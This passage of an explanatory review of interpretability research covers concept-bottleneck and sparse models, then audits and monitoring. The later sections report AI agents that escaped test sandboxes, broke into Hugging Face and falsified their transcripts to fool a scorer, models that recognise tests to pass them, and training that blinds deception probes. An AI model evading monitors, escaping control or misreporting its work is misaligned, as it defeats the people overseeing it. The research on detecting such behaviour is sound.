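If s is 1, a connection of weight 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a connection of weight 0.5 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of about 0.03. The second connection has a quarter of the weight but is more than 150 times as effective, because the first promotes a token that is very unlikely.

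The most effective connections in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. A few features had sensible connections even without this sorting. For example, the largest connections of a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters.

Removing interference still didn't make the map readable. Written out in full, the one-layer model has 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the least effective 70%, which raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38. About 99 million connections remained, 34 times the number of parameters in the model. In a random sample, nearly half of all connections were helpful on average, but an estimated 2.4% of the connections would account for 90% of the total help.

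They suspect that better units would reduce the number more than better filtering. Their model also has only one layer and no normalisation, and their most accurate measurements take too much computation to use on large models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an earlier note from the same group, suggests that global analysis may depend on being able to ignore these weights.

Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem by showing only features that are active on one prompt. Statistics about which features are active together also help. But a graph can still contain interference. The push from "IN" towards "utions" is a real causal effect, so it belongs in the graph, but it would be wrong to read it as something the model had learned to do.

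### Networks with known answers

A researcher can test a mapping method on a network whose mechanism is known in advance. Olah could be sure that the memorised feature was false because he had written the formula for the original network. For transformers, a compiler can translate a short program into weights, so the researcher knows what each step computes and where, and any map that contradicts this is wrong. Compiled networks are usually much tidier than trained ones, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Audits of models with planted goals are more realistic, but the researchers who planted the goal don't know the mechanism behind it.

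Benchmarks compare methods on trained models, where the correct mechanism is usually only a hypothesis. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes the search for a carrying variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations failed to find one. This may be because the model adds without such a variable, because it represents the variable non-linearly, or because the method is too weak.

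The parasite result shows why a higher score on this task wouldn't prove that a map is true. If we count only successful exchanges, the more flexible map is clearly better than rotations, but it found something the model hardly uses. A benchmark that rewards successful exchanges should therefore also test whether removing the proposed variable damages the ability, and whether the same map can produce effects that the algorithm forbids.

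### From weakest to strongest evidence

A researcher can test a map of a model's reasoning with the following checks, each harder to pass by accident than the last.

1. The labels are clear and the parts fit together into a plausible account. A random network may offer convincing labels too.
2. The replacement predicts the same tokens as the original model on ordinary text. It may do so by another mechanism.
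3. The labels score clearly better than labels for a random network, and a second dictionary or another kind of unit gives the same main parts.
4. The replacement and the original respond alike to small changes in their input, including on unusual text.
5. Edits to the original model change its answer as the map predicts, while random edits of the same size don't.
6. The edits also work on names, subjects and wordings that nobody used to build the map or to choose the strength of the edits.
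7. The direction that distinguishes the inputs is the one that changes the answer, and removing it damages the relevant ability but little else.
8. Someone has proposed a rival map that fits the existing results, found an experiment for which the two maps predict different outcomes, and shown that the original model behaves as only one of them predicts. The swap of "Texas" for "California" was an experiment of this kind.

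## Training models whose parts are labelled from the start

Several maps may fit a finished network equally well, but developers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the labels before training and making the model learn to use them. A concept bottleneck model does this by calculating a value for each named concept on a list and basing its output on those values. Researchers first built such models for classification. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea, with a far longer list of concepts, to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026.

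Another approach is to train a model with so few connections that a person can follow them. Researchers still have to label the parts after training, but they have much less to label.

### Where Steerling's labels come from

Guide Labs built an automatic system, Atlas, to label its training text. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics, with small sets for tone, demographic references and alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages.

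To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept and had them rate possible names from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, though the test covered only 34 concepts. The assignments of concepts to passages, which Steerling learns to reproduce even when they are wrong, look weaker. On passages held out from training, a language model judge gave the assigned concepts an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5.

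### Splitting the prediction

Steerling has 32 ordinary layers. After the last one, a concept module splits the activation h into three parts:

- h = k̂ + û + ε

The named part, k̂, is a sum of learned concept directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, û, works the same way, but its 101,196 directions have no labels and the model is free to choose what they stand for. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two parts fail to reproduce. The step from activation to word scores only multiplies and adds, so the score of any word y splits exactly:

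- score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Here W_y is the word's row in the unembedding matrix.

Atlas records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the concept's strengths at the individual tokens, k₁, k₂ and so on, into a probability for the passage:

- probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Three tokens, each with a strength of 0.5, give a probability of 0.875. One loss compares this probability with Atlas's label. A second trains the unnamed part to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

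The module doesn't force predictions through the named concepts. ε makes up any difference, so the three parts always add up to the original h, and in ordinary use the model writes what it would have written without the split. Only training gives the named concepts a role, by randomly dropping ε, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, and often replacing the model's own concept strengths with Atlas's labels. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε entirely from a smaller model. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% when they kept ε, so they kept it in Steerling.

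If Steerling answered the Dallas prompt in two steps, both would take place in the 32 layers before the module, so the module might show concepts related to Texas and to capitals, but not that one led to the other. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model understandable, and they say their concepts mostly describe what passages are about.

### Tracing an output to its sources

Researchers can trace Steerling's output in three ways. To trace it to concepts, they multiply each concept's strength by how much its direction raises the score of the word the model wrote, then add the results over a passage. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each token, so the list is short enough to read.

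Tracing an output to the prompt means asking how the score would change if a token were missing. An ordinary model has no natural way to represent a missing token, but Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64, starting with every position masked and filling in the one it is most confident about. A mask is therefore a familiar sign that information is absent. Madsen and colleagues move a token's embedding from the mask, T_mask, to its actual value, T_x, in S small steps, and average the slopes of the score along the way:

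- influence of x = (T_x − T_mask) · average slope over the S steps

Training supplies only the two ends of this path, a mask or a word, and never a blend of them, although they say that the model was trained on the states along it. A simple check is to mask the token, run the model again and compare the scores.

For a given output, Steerling only finds similar passages in the training data. A small network converts the output's activations into the format of a separate embedding model, and a search returns the closest of the 11 billion stored passages. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity and not influence, so a returned passage may not have taught the model the answer it resembles.

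### Performance and steering

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The next table compares its average benchmark scores with those of similar-sized open models, before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
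| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is fair for the base version, but the instruction-following version is about 20 points behind the stronger models. These comparisons can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in data and training methods.

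A better test compares otherwise similar models with and without the module. Madsen and colleagues did this with much smaller models and found no sign that the module does more harm as computation grows. Loss fell slightly faster with the module. They attribute this to the smallest models, which look unusually bad because the module makes up as much as 89% of their parameters. It makes up about 4% of Steerling's. The results suggest that the module harms performance only modestly, but they are indirect evidence for a model of Steerling's size.

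Steering worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. The researchers then added four short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and for favouring words typical of them. A judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

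| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering makes the model express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the text is worse. Mistral Small scored the text and had also named the concepts, so the scores may be too high. The researchers trained the model to respond to injections, so a successful injection shows that this training worked, but not that the model relies on the concept when nobody is steering it.

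Built-in directions can also have side effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a publishing concept, the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rose. They fixed this by lowering only the scores that the concept would otherwise raise.

In March 2026, before the Steerling paper came out, *Interpretability without actionability* reported an outside test that set the model's concept values by hand. It concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes Steerling's concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the Atlas list is medicine, so the list may have lacked the distinctions needed for clinical questions.

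### What a label can hide

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that isn't covered by its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its value is 0.7 for men's sport and 0.9 for women's. The attribution would correctly show how much "sports" raised each word's score, but a reader wouldn't know that gender had affected the result.

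*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker but still occurs when concepts are restricted to 0 or 1. This is probably because several concepts can form a code together, since ten yes-or-no values allow 1,024 combinations. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) propose separate scores for leakage between the concepts and the task and for leakage between concepts. They found both kinds in concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector.

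The usual remedy is to train the later part of the model on the true labels instead of its own estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) says that this makes leakage impossible, because the later part never learns to read anything extra in the estimates. Steerling's training began this way, but its developers gradually cut the use of true labels to half the time and then to none, since there are no labels when someone uses the model. An experiment on a smaller model shows why they waited. Phasing out the labels early didn't affect its abilities, but the match between concept directions and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Steerling itself scored 3.77 after the labels were gone. This suggests that its directions still promote words that fit their names, but it doesn't measure what else the strengths encode.

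Information can also bypass the named concepts, through the unnamed concepts (û) and the remainder (ε). Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 88% for the base model and 89% for the instruction-following version, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts add 2 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, then the concept contribution is 8/9, or 89%, although named concepts supply only 2/9, or 22%. An auditor would need the share from named concepts reported separately.

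The measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions. This measure detects only linear relationships, so the true overlap could be larger.

Even the low concept loss, 0.002, is weak evidence that Steerling recognises the right concepts. Suppose a passage has eight of the 33,732 labels. A model that ignored the text and gave every label a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, because nearly all labels are absent from any given passage.

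### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, it is hard for a model to spread a concept over many neurons, which should discourage superposition.

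The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86% when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

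The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account of the model does not rely on error nodes or frozen attention patterns.

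One circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list is inside another list. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the explanation of the circuit than the circuit's small size, because nobody had used the error to find the circuit.

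The circuits are not always so clear. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Their simplified account of the bracket circuit covers the main parts, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network, but leaves out other parts with 1,217 more. Some nodes still do several jobs. Others carry information in how active they are, so a label that describes only when they are on is incomplete.

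*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights and reports success for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. This extends what researchers can interpret in small models, including the OpenAI one, but doesn't make the models larger.

### Cost, coverage and frontier models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model as capable as Steerling took 161,000 GPU-hours to train, a sparse one would take between 16 million and 161 million. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and its readability, but Gao and colleagues haven't kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely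 ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Steerling's method takes far fewer resources than the sparse-circuit method, not counting the work of labelling the training text. With the same list of concepts, its module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. The method has also worked in small models that write from left to right. But it covers only the final step of each prediction, while a sparse circuit covers the whole route from prompt to answer, though so far only for simple tasks. A frontier developer would have the resources to add Steerling's module, but would still need other methods to find the intermediate reasoning.

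Neither method can label a model that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a finished ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the ordinary model's predictions when one model's early layers feed the other's later layers.

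The researchers tried this on a four-layer model with two tasks. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated that change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both signals by hand, so the results show that bridges can work but don't establish how often they do.

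They suggest building bridges between a sparse model and a frontier model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because a sparse model of everything the frontier model does would take too much compute. The sparse model would then be a replacement model, so researchers would have to check it against the original, as they do with a transcoder.

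## Using the readings in audits, monitoring and investigations

The frontier models that companies now release don't have labelled parts, so auditors have to work with readings of ordinary models. The evidence that is easiest to collect is what the model writes. Readings take more time and computation, so they are worth making only where easily collected evidence is not enough.

### How much the written reasoning still reveals

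A developer can have a second model check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which this works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

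Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card calls the decrease substantial and finds it at most output lengths. The decrease is therefore unlikely to be only a result of Astra writing less.

The tests measure how much evidence of misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. According to *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI ran them both with and without an incentive for the model to evade the monitor. A decrease without the incentive would mean that the evidence is disappearing even when the model is given no reason to hide it, while a decrease with the incentive could also reflect greater skill at hiding it.

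Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is evidence of ability and doesn't show that the model conceals anything. But a monitor can count on seeing the steps of a plan only if the model needs to write them down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 needs to do that for fewer plans than earlier models did.

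Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which activations pass through the same layers several times, so some of its reasoning is never expressed in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported the story of causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had kept the looped design within limits.

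### Tests that models recognise

Behaviour can also mislead an auditor if the model recognises the test. The best-known case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) reports from the system card that the model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios built to tempt it, and that it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

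Steering the model away from these directions made it voice suspicion less often, and for some directions it also brought back the misaligned actions. The rate of misaligned actions was at most 8–9%, and between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the change.

Even without steering, a model with a true misalignment rate of 3% would take no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios about one time in twenty. The 8–9% comes from the most effective settings, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. It is also no worse than the predecessor's rate of about 11%. The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5 originally scored zero partly because it recognised the tests.

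Researchers disagree about why it depended on that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both accounts predict more misbehaviour once the suspicion is gone, so the steering experiment can't show which is right. Separating them would require looking for a representation of passing the test and checking whether removing it, while leaving the suspicion in place, changed the model's choice.

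The Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to say, gave a similar result without hand-written contrasts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment tests, and that ablating them could bring out malicious behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. It also found "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the readings from these tests, even when the model's output mentioned nothing similar.

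Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe in sentences a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they varied as expected. The explanations mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence, but the suspicion could still be the verbalizer's own inference rather than the target model's. Ablation doesn't have this weakness, because it shows a change in the target's behavior.

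The same doubt applies to good results. OpenAI built a test from an incident in which its agents attacked a real company, and measured how often a model went beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. Sonnet 4.5 also scored zero, and only an intervention on its activations showed how much that score depended on the model recognising the test.

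OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges the problem and describes measuring alignment through fixed tests, observation of real use, and agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of these methods involves reading activations. The post also describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, depending on what the model takes the test to be about.

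### Finding causes and planted goals

The Opus 4.6 audit is the clearest example of a reading that led to a checkable cause. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's explanations named the language well before the model first used it, and described a growing conviction that the user was not a native English speaker.

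One of the prompts mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The NLA's explanations then led them to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with untranslated answers. The evidence of faulty data doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

Anthropic has also used readings to search training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search that flagged transcripts on which a dictionary feature reached the 99th percentile of its activity. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The threshold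 only identifies unusually high activity, so someone still has to read the transcript to decide whether anything went wrong.

Researchers cannot check an audit of real misbehaviour against a known answer, so they also train models to have a particular fault and test whether an audit can find it. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please the biased models that score answers during training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These readings fit the planted faults well, but the researchers knew what the faults were, which makes a word like "secretly" much easier to notice in a long list.

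In a fairer test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model and find the root cause of its behaviour without being told the answer. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines. They could also succeed without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment, which earlier agents had needed. Most outside auditors are in this position, since they may get access to a model but not to all of its training data.

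In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, looking for the ones behind the new behaviour. The method needs no extra training. It helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with planted backdoors, which make them misbehave only on a particular trigger, and in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which the developer always has but outsiders usually have only for open models.

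Researchers also examined models from which dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity had supposedly been removed. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who only asked the models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone, because these methods do lower the models' scores.

### Probes, dictionaries and the cost of reading everything

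An audit can concentrate on a few hundred transcripts, but a monitor has to watch every conversation. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that turns an activation h into a probability that some property is present:

- probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training fits the direction w and the offset b to activations labelled, for example, as honest or dishonest. Once trained, the probe measures only the activation's component along w.

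Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They expected that a classifier limited to a few of the autoencoders' features, each with a readable meaning, would depend less on accidents of its training examples and so work better on new kinds of text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the Astral Codex Ten overview, reports that they generally failed to beat simpler methods on tasks such as lie detection.

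One likely reason is that the two tools are trained to do different things. A dictionary learns to reconstruct activations, and the difference between honest and dishonest answers may be a small part of them, spread over many features or lost in the reconstruction error. A probe learns to detect that difference directly and can use the whole activation. Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern with neurons, which detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

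Dictionaries are still useful for audits, because a probe can detect only a property for which someone has collected examples. Nobody would have trained a probe for guilt about emptying files. It makes sense to use dictionaries, lenses or neurons to discover what to look for, and then to train a probe to detect it.

The compute required supports the same conclusion. The following figures are estimates for a reading at one layer of a model the size of Qwen3-32B, which performs about 32 billion multiplications for each token.

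| Reading of one token | Multiplications | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for one property | 5,120 | less than a millionth |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 336 million | 1% |
| Jacobian lens over the whole vocabulary | about 800 million | 2.5% |
| Second model of the same size reading the text | 32 billion | 100% |
| NLA explanation of 500 tokens | 16 trillion | 500 times |

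A developer could run a thousand probes on every token with little added compute. Monitoring the text takes far more compute, and OpenAI's system card says that monitoring all of Astra's external work with tools requires a significant amount.

Readings that take little compute still produce too many false alarms when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain it, and a probe flags 90 of these but also 1% of the rest. That makes 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred is correct. The alarms can still help show where to use more computation. Using an NLA to explain ten positions in each flagged conversation would mean explaining about 100,000 activations, compared with 2 billion for every position in all million conversations, if each has 2,000 tokens.

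Probes can also fail without any obvious sign when the text changes. Henry recalls a neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, that seemed to represent one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset in 2021. He would first test whether a probe still works on different data, but says he hasn't yet done so with his own. He also points out that his probes detect whether a concept is present, not what the model intends. For example, a model represents malware whether it agrees or refuses to write it.

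### Training against a reading

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe for deception responds. Training can lower the penalty by making the model deceive less, or by changing how the model represents deception so that later layers still use the representation but the probe no longer detects it. If the probe stops responding, the developer cannot tell from the probe alone which of these happened.

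Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues drove a probe's recall to zero, so that it missed every case it was supposed to catch. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, both of which the developer of a commercial model has and an ordinary user lacks.

Written reasoning carries the same risk, and a developer can create the pressure unintentionally. If a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may select for good behaviour or for behaviour that the monitor misses. Even training meant to improve a model's reasoning can make a reading harder to interpret. After the reflection training described earlier, researchers needed an ablation experiment to show that the ethical words in the lens affected the model's behaviour.

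The obvious precaution is to keep some readings out of training and use them only as checks. If the probe used in training stops detecting deception while a separate probe, a lens or a behavioural test still finds signs of it, the training has probably hidden the problem. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by Henry, argues that a reading can be useful without catching everything, as long as it carries some signal and doesn't fail in the same cases as the other safeguards.

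### Two kinds of incident investigation

In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, along with messages the agents had posted to one another. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either.

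The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete these transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had false or altered passages. All the changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

Readings of the agents' activations would have been useful here, but the investigators had no way to get them. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-32B, storing every layer's activations as they occur takes about 0.66 megabytes per token at ordinary precision, or about 655 gigabytes per million tokens. Anyone with the weights can avoid this by running the saved text through the model again, which recreates nearly the same activations. But METR reported that it couldn't query the main model involved, a research model, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Rerunning an altered transcript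 would give the activations for the altered text, so an investigator would also need a copy of the transcript that the agents couldn't reach.

However, the incident isn't a simple argument for reading activations. OpenAI's usual monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running at the time, and according to the company's report, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It is less clear whether this cheaper method would be enough for a model as hard to monitor as Astra.

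Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate the company's own incidents. Lindsey describes considerable work on these cases, including recent cybersecurity incidents and one that arose during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. He writes that such investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of its situation led to the decision.

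A transcript alone may not show whether a model that attacked a real server knew the server was real or took it for part of an exercise, because the model can send exactly the same commands in both cases. The difference matters for deciding what to fix. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. If representations such as "fictional" were active during the attack, and removing them made the model stop, that would support the misconfiguration explanation. If the model carried on without them, that explanation would look much weaker.

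The people who examined the Hugging Face break-in came from outside the company but had no internal readings, whereas Anthropic's team can read the models but works for the company that made them. OpenAI has since moved towards combining outside scrutiny with internal readings. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

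### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent months making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful, and says it learned far more from trying to put them to practical use.

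The other main reason was that the field's successes had come from very incomplete understanding. Sonnet 4.5 was the team's leading example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. The team also judged that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting over long stretches in complicated environments.

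Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that his team had historically tried to understand models fully by describing their parts and how they interact. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. His reasons have more to do with urgency than disappointment, as written reasoning is becoming less reliable and there are more incidents to explain. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, but not at the level of individual parts.

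Neither laboratory claims that full reverse-engineering is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that it might work with more time and investment, and says that others shouldn't necessarily stop pursuing it. Critics of the change think this concedes too little. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that looking inside a model takes a lot of work, and that interpretability then has to compete on the same tasks with methods that don't look inside. The research that survives is whatever does best on those tasks, and it may not be the research that improves understanding. Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's post, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. A reply pointed out that most progress comes from small improvements.

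Cammarata's essay on neurons argues that the original goal may be easier than people thought. If most neurons have a recognisable main function, Cammarata expects that researchers can study the network directly and have AI agents run many experiments on it. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers Cammarata's essay an important advance but sees nothing in it to suggest that interpretability is about to be solved.

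So far, the record favours the pragmatic approach, since every practical success described above relied on a partial reading rather than a complete map. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, however, the researchers knew to look for signs that the model suspected a test because it had said so in most of the scenarios. If later models stop writing such thoughts down, researchers will have to work out what to look for from the activations alone.

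A complete map would also let an auditor conclude that something is absent from the model, which partial readings can't establish. For example, when a probe finds no deception, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way that the probe misses. To rule out the second possibility, an auditor needs to know what the rest of the network is doing.
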